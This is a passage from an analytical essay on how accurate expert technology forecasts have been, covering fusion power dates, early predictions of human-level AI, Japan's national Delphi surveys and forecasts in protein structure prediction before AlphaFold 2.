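Fusion researchers attribute the missed dates to a lack of money. The 1976 plan gave projections for five levels of funding. With the maximum useful effort, a demonstration reactor might run in about 1990, and with a slightly slower program, in the early to mid-1990s. The date was 1998 in the reference case and the early 21st century with moderate funding. At the lowest level, the planners warned, a practical fusion power system "might never be built." They put the total cost at roughly $15 billion in 1978 dollars.

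Congress wrote the goal into law in 1980, with a budget of $20 billion over 20 years. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried the law out. Dean writes that the first test reactor was the only major machine in the plan that the United States built. Much the same happened to the 2025 date. The 1990 panel had assumed that annual funding would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996, but the 1996 budget was $244 million. Later official plans left out the date.

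This is a good defense of the American dates, because the planners wrote down their condition in advance and it was not met. But Dean chaired the committee behind the 1976 plan, so he is defending his own forecast. He also says that an experiment the 1990 panel wanted would probably have achieved ignition by 2004 if anyone had built it, but nobody can check that.

Some projects that got their funding were also late. The National Ignition Facility, a multibillion-dollar laser in California paid for by defense programs, was supposed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. In 2022, it first got more energy out of the fuel than the lasers put in. ITER, an international reactor under construction in France, was due to start in 2025. It is now due to start in 2034 and to use full fusion fuel in 2039, according to Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price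 hike*. Nuclear Engineering International explains that starting in 2025 would have meant running a machine with known defects. Lack of money does not explain these delays, though it may explain why there was no demonstration reactor by 1998.

The defense also doesn't help someone who only wants to know the date. "1998 if Congress pays" may be sound engineering, but getting a date from it requires predicting whether Congress will pay, and plasma physicists have no special skill at that.

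### Early dates for human-level AI

Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts of human-level AI, meaning a machine that can match people across the whole range of mental work. He did this for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder that wanted to know whether AI had a history of hype. He tracked down many of the original sources and found that several of the field's pioneers had been far too optimistic.

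In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, said that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1959 that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half. In 1962 he gave 1978 as the date for a machine that could set off an explosion in science, and by 1970 he had moved that date back 16 years, to about 1994, plus or minus ten years. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

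Two of the best-known quotations are more doubtful. A 1970 Life magazine article quoted Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the same article calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and says a robot that could barely get down a corridor had the skills to explore the Moon. The other quotation is Simon's 1960 statement that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do." Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it less extreme, since Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs. This defense is weak because comparative advantage depends on which jobs machines do relatively better, so people could keep one even if machines could do everything.

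Many researchers may not have shared these hopes. Most early papers on AI gave no dates, and Muehlhauser suspects that doubters had less reason to write down their predictions. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off. At a discussion in 1961, John McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce of Bell Labs to be more hopeful. Pierce, who said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long.

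The best evidence on this view is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Of these, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years. The 27% were certainly too early, but the largest group, unlike the field's famous and influential optimists, expected it after 2022.

Muehlhauser puts the peak of this optimism between 1956 and 1973, after which few experts talked about human-level AI as something to expect soon. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. For the years from 1971 to 1992, the collection of forecasts he examined has just three individual predictions of human-level AI, all based on trends in computing power.

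### The 95 predictions

For years the standard study of such dates was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). It used 257 predictions about AI that two researchers at the Singularity Institute, which worked on the risks of advanced AI, had found in the literature since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

Armstrong converted each of the 95 predictions to a single year. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint. He counted a survey of many experts as one prediction, using the median answer. He left the date unchanged if the forecast was for something somewhat above or below human level. He had to use his judgment to assign a year to vague phrases such as "during this century".

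The resulting dates varied widely, often by 50 years, but many fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of 62 predictions labeled "expert," 21 (34%) put human-level AI in that range, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) labeled "non-expert." The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions could not be told apart from non-expert predictions, or from those that had already failed.

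The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. The 62 were predictions coded as "expert authority," one of eight labels for how someone had reached a date. The label covered experts who relied on intuition and outsiders who relied on experts. An expert who gave an argument would be counted with the non-experts. Five people, including Good and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed that the conclusion was flawed and blamed a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data.

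Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field, and the groups no longer looked alike.

| Group | Predicted 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

These groups are small, and the table does not show who was right, but it removes the evidence that expertise made no difference. The cluster is still there but weaker, and it is strongest among futurists and people who were trying to build general AI.

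The sample is also a problem, because about 70% of the forecasts come from three sources. Muehlhauser looked at a cleaned-up version of the same collection, with 65 individual forecasts. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. If people with different acquaintances had collected the forecasts, they might have found quite different dates.

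The similarity to the failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems that experts set their dates too early. People in the 1960s and people in the 2000s tended to choose dates a similar number of years ahead, but a constant yearly chance of success would also produce that pattern. Most of the dates had not yet passed in 2012, so nobody could say whether they were too early.

### Why a date might come out too early

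One suggested cause is that people who need funding have a reason to promise early results. The AI researcher Patrick Winston told Fortune in 1982 that when funding was scarce, "we found ourselves locked into ever-increasing exaggeration." Neuhauser writes that Helion's bold dates helped it raise $1.5 billion. But broken promises can also reduce funding. Senior AI researchers warned in 1984 that inflated expectations could lead to an "AI winter," so some of them had a reason to be cautious. Salesmanship may not explain the high share of near dates among people building general AI, because people who already believe that a goal is close are more likely to work on it.

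A better-supported cause is that forecasters count only the steps they know about. Early AI researchers thought a program that played great chess would have captured the core of human thinking. Good argued in 1962 that the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a young Newton's only slightly more than that. The 1982 Fortune article called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy," the belief that success with a simple system is the first step toward an intelligent machine.

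Fusion has had the same trouble. In the 1950s, physicists worked out most of the basic ways to confine the hot fuel, but it proved far harder to contain than they had hoped. Many steps remain even after ignition. According to Arianna Gleason, a physicist quoted by Gizmodo, the National Ignition Facility fires its lasers one to three times a day, while a power plant would need about ten shots a second. That is more than 860,000 shots a day, each needing a flawless fuel pellet. The plant would also have to make its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen, at rates nobody has yet demonstrated.

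Armstrong and Sotala distinguish grind from insight, much as AlQuraishi distinguishes engineering problems from scientific ones. Many AI forecasts were based on the assumption that grind alone would produce human-level AI once computers matched the power of a brain, but they didn't show that no new ideas were needed. Experts also do best when they make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. People who predict human-level AI get almost no such practice and may wait decades for an answer.

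The last explanation, the "Maes–Garreau law", is that people predict human-level AI for about the time they expect to die, just soon enough for it to save them. Armstrong and Sotala could test this on 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If predictions were spread evenly over the 30 years before and after that date, about 17% would fall in that window, so the idea has little support. A related theory is that forecasters choose dates 15 to 25 years away because these are soon enough to make their work sound relevant but too late to embarrass them during their careers. The cluster of predictions in that range fits this theory, but it fits honest uncertainty equally well, and the study could not distinguish between them.

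### AI dates that are now falling due

Simon's date for chess and Good's date of 1978 were both too early, but progress up to late 2026 undermines the rule that people drew from them, that AI always takes longer than forecasters say. AI systems now complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

In 2010, a forecast of human-level AI in 15 to 25 years meant 2025 to 2035. That window has just opened, and the forecast no longer looks foolish. Whether it proves right will depend partly on how human-level AI is defined. Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, meaning that it could pass for a person in conversation. That is a much easier standard to meet than being able to do any job a person can. By the stricter standard, human-level AI has not arrived, so a forecast of 2025 was a little early. But seven of the 95 predictions put it after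 2100, and those now look much too late.

Adding decades to an AI expert's predicted date would have made it more accurate in 1960 but probably less accurate in 2010. Of the three groups in the 1972 survey, the 42% who answered "more than 50 years" have been the most accurate so far, and the period they named began only in 2022.

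## The view that large expert panels are a usable guide

The famous mistakes came mostly from individuals, and the missed fusion dates came mostly from people who ran or promoted fusion research. People who trust expert forecasts more would ask hundreds of experts and take the median answer. One scientist may be too pessimistic after a bad summer, as Wilbur Wright was, while another may be too optimistic because they hope for a grant. If such errors differ from person to person, they partly cancel out in a large group. The median also resists extreme answers, because "never" moves it no further than a date just after the middle one. But pooling cannot remove an error that most of the experts share, so the case for panels depends on how accurate their past forecasts have been.

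The best-known way to pool expert opinion is a Delphi survey, a questionnaire that the same panel answers at least twice, with a summary of the group's earlier answers provided between rounds. Gordon and Helmer published the first one in 1964 at RAND, an American research organization. *Delphi* (2016), a guide to the method, names anonymity and feedback as its two essential features. Participants do not know who else is taking part, so a famous or eloquent member cannot sway them. The organizers also send everyone a summary of the reasons behind extreme answers.

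### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan has the longest record. It has run a national Delphi survey about every five years since 1971, as Yokoo (2011) describes in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* She works at NISTEP, the government institute that has run the surveys since the fifth one. Each survey lists hundreds of possible developments, called topics, such as an HIV vaccine or a nationwide emergency medical network. Experts say how important each one is and when they expect it. The organizers take the median date as the predicted year. In the second round, respondents see these results and can change their answers.

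| Survey | Topics | Responses | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 2,482 | To 2000 |
| 1977 | 656 | 1,316 | To 2005 |
| 1982 | 800 | 1,727 | To 2010 |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2,007 | To 2015 |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2,385 | To 2020 |

In late 2009, twelve groups of experts graded every topic on all five lists as fully, partly or not realized. About 70% of the topics were at least partly realized. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, gives 69%, 68%, 73% and 66% for the first four surveys. Life science, health, safety and the environment did well, while transport and energy did badly. Topics with early dates came true more often than those with late ones.

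Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, and in medicine it accounted for more than three-quarters of the unrealized topics. In energy, transport and space, cost was often a problem too. Some topics failed because something else met the same need first, especially in communications. The 1992 panel had expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, wide industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008, and verification methods that would make large programs error-free by 2009.

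### What the 70% measures

"Partly realized" is a generous grade. According to the Japanese original of Yokoo's article, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか* (横尾, 2010), it covers topics of which only some part has come true, and topics that have come true on one reading of the wording but not clearly on others.

The 1992 topics that came more than five years early show how loosely "realized" can be applied. The assessors graded all thirteen as only partly realized. One was an explanation of how thought relates to nerve cell activity in the brain, and another was an understanding of individual aging that doctors could use in therapy. The panel had expected both in 2018. A third, expected in 2016, was a balance in the earth's heat budget, achieved through cleaner energy and less waste heat. Few people would say that any of these had happened by 2009.

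The assessors could also be strict. They graded a 1987 topic on electronic newspapers delivered by satellite or broadcast signal as unrealized for lack of demand, although many people were reading newspapers on the internet by 2009.

The larger problem is that nobody compared the predicted years with the actual ones. Yokoo says this was because it is sometimes hard to pin down when a topic was realized. The 70% therefore measures only whether topics were realized, so a topic predicted for 1985 but realized in 2008 counts as a success.

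The rates for the separate surveys also support this. The 1971 topics had 16 more years to come true than the 1987 topics, yet the two rates are nearly equal, at 69% and 66%. If every topic had a median date 20 years away and a constant yearly chance of being realized, about 53% would come true within 22 years and about 73% within 38. Yokoo found that extra time turned partly realized topics into fully realized ones, but that the remaining 30% or so stayed unrealized. The first grade may mostly show that a topic was a sensible direction for research, which is useful but does not indicate when it will be realized.

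The forecasts may also have helped to bring about some of the results. Cuhls argues that counting realized topics is the wrong test, because the surveys exist to help governments and companies choose what to work on. In 1972, Japanese ministries used the first survey's results to encourage companies to invest in the fax machine. A government can also drop a subject after reading a forecast about it, and the forecast would then count as a failure. Cuhls's argument is a fair defense of the surveys as a planning tool, but it makes the 70% weaker evidence that experts can foresee events they do not influence.

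### Errors in both directions

The surveys contain clear errors in both directions. In 1992 the panel gave 46 life-science topics, about half of the topics in that field, a date of 2010 or later. The assessors judged 29 of them (63%) at least partly realized by the end of 2009. If the median dates had been accurate, fewer than half should have come that soon. In energy and space, which also had many distant dates, only one or two topics were early.

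Most of the early arrivals in life science were not very early. Only five of the 29 had dates of 2015 or later. The other 24 had dates between 2010 and 2014, and some may have been only a year early. The generous grade will also have added some. Across all fields, assessors looking back about 20 years after a survey found that 20 to 30% of the topics with later dates had already come at least partly true. If each topic had the same chance of coming true every year, with a median wait of 25 years, about 43% would have come true by then. So the panels' distant dates were not too late in general, though they may have been in life science, the field that includes protein structure prediction.

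NISTEP's *Contribution of Science and Technology to Future Society* (2010) notes that goals in life science and medicine stay the same for decades, and that the Delphi method is weak at predicting breakthroughs. Yokoo warns against the stereotype that such goals must take a long time to achieve.

Her main example is cloning. In 1971 the panel expected a way to copy laboratory animals from ordinary body cells by 2000. The sixth survey asked when livestock would be cloned from body cells, and the panel predicted 2015. In February 1997, just after the experts replied, scientists announced Dolly, a sheep cloned from a body cell. The 1971 forecast was within three years of that date, closer than the 1997 forecast, which was 18 years too late.

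The second error is smaller than it looks, because the Japanese wording of the 1997 topic refers to practical use and Dolly was only a first success. But experts who thought the first success was weeks away would probably not have expected practical use to take another 18 years. In her Japanese original, Yokoo also warns against giving the 1971 panel too much credit. In her view, its date of 2000 meant only that about half the experts thought cloning was possible in the long run.

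Experts made the opposite error about preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer through the body. The dates in the table come from Yokoo. Where a survey has two dates, experts in medicine and in life science answered separately.

| Survey | What the panel expected | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Practical methods to prevent metastasis | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | Effective measures against it | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
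| 1987 | The same | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | Practical use of effective measures | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
| 2009 | A drug that prevents it | 2023 | 14 |
| 2009 | General clinical use of the drug | 2032 | 23 |

Assessors in 2009 judged the topic unrealized, so six predicted dates had already passed without success. The two expert groups' predictions were never more than four years apart, though both were wrong by much more than that. Close agreement between panels is therefore no sign that either is right.

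As with fusion, the predicted date could recede like this without any mistake by the panel if the chance of success were the same every year. Each list had hundreds of topics, so some dates were bound to keep receding, and Yokoo picked this topic because its date did. The forecast is still a poor guide for a patient or a funder, who would have heard "about 15 years" for three decades.

### How a median can hide an informed minority

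A breakthrough usually starts with a small group, whose forecasts barely move the median of a large panel. Suppose 90 experts give dates spread evenly from 2005 to 2025, with a median of 2015. Ten more, who have seen unpublished results, answer 1998. The median of all 100 is still about 2014, and a reader who sees only the median would not know that a tenth of the panel expected success almost at once.

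In 1986, physicists discovered materials that conduct electricity without resistance at much higher temperatures than before. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba, 2016) reports that a Japanese survey had gone out a few months earlier, and that some respondents had commented that such a result might come soon. Their view seems to have been lost in the combined answer. But to use those comments as a forecast, someone would have had to pick them out before the discovery, and other respondents may have been just as hopeful about things that never happened.

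The second round of a Delphi survey can make this worse, because it encourages people to move toward the majority. Yokoo and Koshiba measured the effect in the 2014 survey, which had 932 topics. 4,309 experts answered the first round and 1,933 answered the second. The median date changed for about 20% of the topics, usually moving two or three years later. The spread of answers narrowed for about half of the topics, often to about five years.

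Most people kept their answers in the second round, but those who changed them tended to move toward the most common answer. About a fifth of the answers that predicted technical success by 2020 moved later. About a fifth of those that predicted it after 2031 changed, mostly to dates at least five years earlier. The respondents had seen each other's dates but no new evidence about the problems, so the narrower spread makes the panel look surer than it had reason to be. NISTEP based its main analysis that year on the first round, to keep more of the unusual answers.

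The 2014 dates also left out the doubters, because only respondents who said that a topic would be realized could give a year. If 80 of 100 experts give a date and 20 say it will never happen, the published date is the median of the 80 dates, by which only 40 of the 100 experts expect success. The date by which half the panel expects success is later, so leaving out the doubters makes the panel look more optimistic than it is.

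The answers also fell on round years more often than real knowledge would justify. In the first round, 607 of 931 median dates for technical success were exactly 2020 or 2025. The experts probably meant "in about five years" and "in about ten years". By the end of 2025, 865 of the 931 dates had passed, so assessors could now check whether the second round had made them more accurate.

### Other collections of technology forecasts

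The Japanese result is hard to interpret because there is little to compare it with. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much from them, partly because many were too vague to judge. The few systematic evaluations it found had many of the same limitations.

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by that year. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45 forecasts had a good average rating and were counted as accurate. The share was about 80% in computing and communications. The experts gave high ratings to the wide use of computers in business and low ratings to human hibernation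 and mining with nuclear explosives.

Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016) concludes that they probably didn't mean something weaker. Their next list, of "less likely" innovations, had odds as high as 83%, so the first hundred must have ranked above that. If so, they were hugely overconfident. But Muehlhauser adds that nobody asked other experts about the same 100 items in 1967, so we cannot tell whether 45% was a good result for such a list.

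Science-fiction writers had similar scores. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky had researchers search the nonfiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Asimov and Clarke were right about half the time and Heinlein about 35% of the time. In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road.

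Karnofsky wanted to know whether long-range forecasts about AI deserve attention, and he considers these results good enough to conclude that they do. The scoring involved a lot of judgment. Many of the predictions had no date, so the researchers gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated ones. They also marked Heinlein's forecast that one electronic brain would control all aircraft as correct, then agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected to the published score.

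Military forecasts did better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) examined 81 forecasts for about 2020 that five authors, one of whom had written a novel, made in the 1990s. Ten senior scientists at the US Army judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, at least as a tested system, and they could give partial credit. The average score was 0.76, with 0.87 for information technology and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and other physical systems. But Kott and Perconti dropped vague statements and turned "possible if research succeeds" into a plain prediction. They also did not count technologies that the forecasters had failed to foresee.

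Kott and Perconti also describe a small evaluation of a Delphi survey on mental health care. In 1981 its panel predicted that nine developments would happen within 30 years and that nine others would not. Thirteen of the 18 predictions were right. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 20.

| Forecasts | Number | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese panels, 1971 to 1992 | 4,320, with repeats | At least partly realized by late 2009 | About 70% |
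| Kahn and Wiener, 1967 | 100 | Good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Asimov and Clarke | Those 30 or more years ahead | Researchers' judgment | About half |
| Heinlein | Those 30 or more years ahead | Researchers' judgment | About 35% |
| Military authors, 1990s | 81 | Tested system exists, with partial credit | 76% |
| Mental health panel, 1981 | 18 | Happened or did not, as predicted | 72% |

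The table does not show that panels beat individuals, since the military authors had the highest score and were not a panel. The forecasts also differed greatly in difficulty, and a list of safe predictions can outscore a list of bold ones, whatever method produced them. Accuracy also varies greatly by subject. *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments* reports that George Wise sorted old forecasts into 18 areas in 1976, and the share that proved right ranged from 18% in housing to 78% in the best area. Panels can also fail badly. In *Should we trust the oracle?*, Kreling describes how contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast later reviewed their answers and found them too optimistic.

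### Errors measured in years

A few studies have checked whether forecasts got the timing right. The most useful is *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), a peer-reviewed comparison of forecasting methods. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), it grew out of work for the US Department of Defense in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and were able to check 1,055 of them.

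Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the actual wait for the event was within 30% of the predicted wait. So a ten-year forecast had to come true after 7 to 13 years, and a 20-year forecast after 14 to 26. Kott and Perconti report that 38 to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

Even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would score low on this test. If the yearly chance of an event is constant, only 21% of events will happen within 30% of the correct median wait, however long that wait is. If the yearly chance starts near zero and rises steadily, about 40% will. The shorter-range forecasts did about as well as a perfect forecaster would in the second case, and the longer-range ones did worse than a perfect forecaster would in either.

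The difference in scoring rules also explains much of the apparent gap between the 14% and the 76% for military technology. Kott and Perconti call their figure far higher, but they counted a system that was ready in 2005 as a success even though it was forecast for 2020. If the median dates were correct and each system had a constant yearly chance of becoming ready, the same set of forecasts would score 50% on their rule and 21% on the stricter one.

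Forecasts from the TechCast project seem to have come closer. Its experts estimated when 30% of users in industrialized countries would adopt a technology. According to a 2013 article by Halal that Kott and Perconti summarize, forecasts ten years ahead varied by about plus three to minus one year. But adoption is easier to foresee than discovery because the technology often already exists. The accuracy check also seems to have relied on experts' opinions of whether adoption had reached 30%.

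Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early. This is evidence against adding a fixed number of years to every expert's date, and against assuming that technology always comes sooner than experts think. But measuring error in years leaves out predicted events that still have not happened, since they have no date to compare with the forecast.

They also found that events predicted by experts came true more often than those predicted by any other method, but that quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave more accurate dates. That fits the Japanese surveys, where most topics came at least partly true but the dates for cloning and metastasis were badly wrong. Extending a trend requires someone to have measured it for years, which is rare for an unsolved scientific problem. Protein structure prediction had the CASP scores from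 1994 on.

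## What protein scientists predicted before 2020

Protein structure prediction is now a standard example of a result that surprised the experts. In the usual account, they thought a solution was still decades away when AlphaFold 2 appeared. The best-known source is *AlphaFold* (2020), DeepMind's November 30 announcement of its CASP14 results. It quotes Venki Ramakrishnan, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of the ribosome and was then president of the Royal Society. He said the advance had come "decades before many people in the field would have predicted."

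Ramakrishnan was reporting other people's beliefs, and he did so after the results came out. He named no forecaster and no year, and "many people" could mean most of the field or a large minority. "Would have predicted" also suggests that he was guessing what colleagues would have said if asked, rather than recalling forecasts they had made. He knew the field well, but he was known for measuring structures, not predicting them. His comment also appeared in a company's announcement of its own success, which was unlikely to include a lukewarm one.

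Other scientists remembered much the same. *AI revolutions in biology* (October 2021) describes the solution as something that "most of us did not expect to happen in our lifetimes." John Moult, who started CASP, said in DeepMind's announcement that he had worked on the problem for a long time, "wondering if we'd ever get there." Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who had helped to assess the CASP14 entries, called the result astonishing in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021).

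The scientists' surprise was probably real, because people who know how something turned out tend to think they expected it, and these scientists said they hadn't. But their surprise is weak evidence of when they had expected a solution. Moult had doubted whether the field would ever succeed, which is different from expecting it to succeed in 2050, and a scientist can be astonished by a result that comes only eight years early.

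The date of a prediction also matters, because "decades away" would have been correct for most of the problem's history. The solution was 48 years away when Anfinsen gave his Nobel lecture in 1972 and 26 years away when CASP began in 1994. The prediction would have been wrong only after about 2000, so the best test is what protein scientists wrote in the twenty years before AlphaFold 2.

### Reviews that named no year

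Early researchers were hopeful but vague. John Kendrew and his colleagues published the first rough structure of a globular protein in 1958 and found it far less regular than they had expected. Dill and MacCallum quote them as hoping that the principles behind it would emerge "at a later stage of the analysis." Some researchers then hoped to predict structures from simple patterns in the sequence, such as the order of oily and water-loving residues, but these patterns were not enough. By the late 1970s structure prediction "seemed impossible", according to Dill and colleagues, who wrote in 2008 that the field had since done far better than anyone had then expected.

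In 2005 the journal Science included the question "Can we predict how proteins will fold?" in a list of 125 important unsolved problems. According to the entry, which Dill and colleagues quote, a protein finds its shape in tens of microseconds, while the same task takes "30 years of computer time." That figure is the time a computer would have to run, not a forecast of how long scientists would need to solve the problem.

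Two years later, Dill and colleagues published a review titled *The protein folding problem: when will it be solved?* In the abstract, they described progress but did not give a date. They wrote that structure prediction "has now become quite good" and that even the puzzle of how proteins fold so fast seemed to have an answer.

In their longer review of 2008, they reported that programs could often predict the structure of a small protein to within about 2 to 6 Å, which shows what they meant by "quite good". The remaining challenges included getting errors routinely below 3 Å, especially for large proteins and those with no known relatives. Predictors also had trouble with proteins that sit in cell membranes and with how proteins attach to each other. The same year, Science ran an article headlined "Problem Solved", with an asterisk leading to the words "sort of".

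When Dill and MacCallum returned to the question in 2012, they thought it was "no longer useful" to ask whether the problem was solved, because protein folding had grown from one puzzle into a field of research. But they listed accurate structure prediction among the things the field could not consistently do. The best models were accurate enough for practical use on only about 10% of CASP targets.

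The table lists what these works say about how close a solution was, and whether the passage gives a year.

| Written in | Source | State of structure prediction | Year for a solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | Anfinsen's Nobel lecture | Possible in principle, because the sequence determines the shape | None |
| 2005 | Science's list of 125 questions | An open question | None |
| 2007 | Dill and colleagues, abstract | "Quite good" | None |
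| 2008 | Dill and colleagues, list of challenges | Small proteins often roughly right, large ones still hard | None |
| 2008 | Science headline | Solved, "sort of" | None |
| 2012 | Dill and MacCallum | Accurate enough to use for about 10% of CASP targets | None |

None of these passages describes a solution as either decades away or close. Someone who read them in 2008 would probably have concluded that the problem was partly solved and that steady improvement would solve the rest. But people who privately expected to wait until 2040 could also have written every one of these sentences.

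Scientists who write reviews also have reasons to emphasize progress. Dill and MacCallum end their review by arguing that basic science often pays off in unexpected ways, a point they thought worth repeating when science budgets were under pressure. A forecast of thirty more years of work would not have supported that argument.

These scientists were better at predicting where progress would come from than when it would come. In 2008 Dill and colleagues wrote that structure prediction had become as much a problem of machine learning and inference as of physics. In 2012 Dill and MacCallum wrote that new methods for working out from sequences alone which residues touch each other promised to make predictions more accurate. AlphaFold 1 built on those methods.

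### The nearest questions in Japan's surveys

Unlike the reviews, Japan's national Delphi surveys asked experts for dates. For NISTEP's *The 8th Science and Technology Foresight Survey Summary* (2005), 226 life-science experts answered both rounds of questions about 65 topics in their field. Predicting a protein's structure from its sequence is not among the 20 topics they rated most important, or among the most important life-science topics in NISTEP's 2001 survey. But both surveys asked about related problems.

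| Survey | Topic | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Inferring the functions of new proteins from DNA sequences | 2009 | 8 |
| 2001 | Predicting what a protein does from its structure | 2012 | 11 |
| 2005 | Predicting various functions of a genome from its DNA sequence | 2014 | 9 |
| 2005 | Predicting a protein's activity and interactions from its structure | 2015 | 10 |
| 2005 | Designing proteins that recognize any chosen molecule | 2019 | 14 |

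In the 2005 survey, the panel predicted when each technology would first work and when people could use it in products or services. The table gives the earlier date, which is the one to compare with 2020 because a good result in CASP would count as a technology that works. For the three topics from that survey, the panel expected practical use 8 to 11 years later, in 2022, 2026 and 2029.

These dates are weak evidence of when the panel expected structure prediction to be solved. A method for inferring a protein's activity from its structure can use a structure measured in a laboratory, so the panel could expect such a method by 2015 without expecting computers to predict structures. The design topic, which the panel thought was 14 years away, is more closely related to structure prediction because a designer has to know what shape a new sequence will take.

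The survey is more useful for showing what this panel considered distant. The panel's median date for the technology to work was 2020 or earlier for 52 of the 65 life-science topics, and after 2025 for only four. Those four included how the brain's circuits form, how the brain produces dreams, and artificial cells that could perform some functions of real ones. If these experts had thought structure prediction was more than two decades away, they would have put it among the hardest problems on their list. That would be surprising, because specialists called structure prediction "quite good" two years later.

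The comparison has limits. The organizers mostly chose topics they thought achievable by 2035, and they warned that the topics did not cover each field systematically. Structure prediction could therefore be absent from the top of the list because they thought it too close, too far off or too narrow. The panel also covered all of the life sciences, so few of its members can have been specialists in structure prediction.

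### AlQuraishi's written forecasts

The best-documented forecast comes from AlQuraishi, who entered his own method in CASP13 in 2018. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, a blog post from that December, he plotted the best entrants' average GDT_TS on the hard targets. AlphaFold 1's gain over the previous round was nearly twice the recent average gain. He wrote that if progress continued at this faster rate, the average score might reach about 85 in two more rounds, or four years. He thought people could then say the problem was solved for the overall course of the chain.

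He saw "no real reason to believe" that the trend would continue without new ideas, because laboratories were not releasing new structures at an increasing rate and the field could not simply wait for more data. Even the best entries were much further from a solution by a stricter score that gives more weight to fine detail.

AlQuraishi also suspected that people had left the CASP13 meeting "a bit too optimistic." He pointed out that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event and that its excellent engineering might not produce the same gain again. He wrote this just after meeting with many of the leading researchers, so it is useful evidence of what they thought, though he did not say when they expected a solution. If they were more hopeful than he was, and he could imagine a solution of sorts in four years, most of them probably did not think it was decades away.

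In May 2019, a journal published a shorter version of the post as *AlphaFold at CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2019). AlQuraishi kept the target of about 85 but now expected it to take about five years to reach. That moved the date from late 2022 to 2024, although less than six months had passed since the post and CASP had held no new round. He also called the problem "far from solved", particularly for practical uses such as drug discovery.

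He had become almost certain that methods comparing related sequences would improve, even without new ideas, because the number of known protein sequences was growing so fast. He thought that predicting any structure from a single sequence, with no relatives to compare, would almost certainly require conceptual breakthroughs. The 2020 result did not test that second claim, because AlphaFold 2 also compares related sequences.

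AlQuraishi described what would happen if the trend continued but not how likely he thought that was, so neither version is a median date. His doubts suggest that his median date for reaching 85 was later than 2022, though the text doesn't indicate how much later.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 on all targets and 87.0 on the hardest ones. The second figure is the fairer comparison because his forecast was about hard targets, although people usually quote the first. He had predicted a mean and DeepMind reported a median, and a few bad models could have pulled the mean below 87. Even so, AlphaFold 2 roughly reached the level he had predicted for 2022, two years early.

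### The forecasts he remembered

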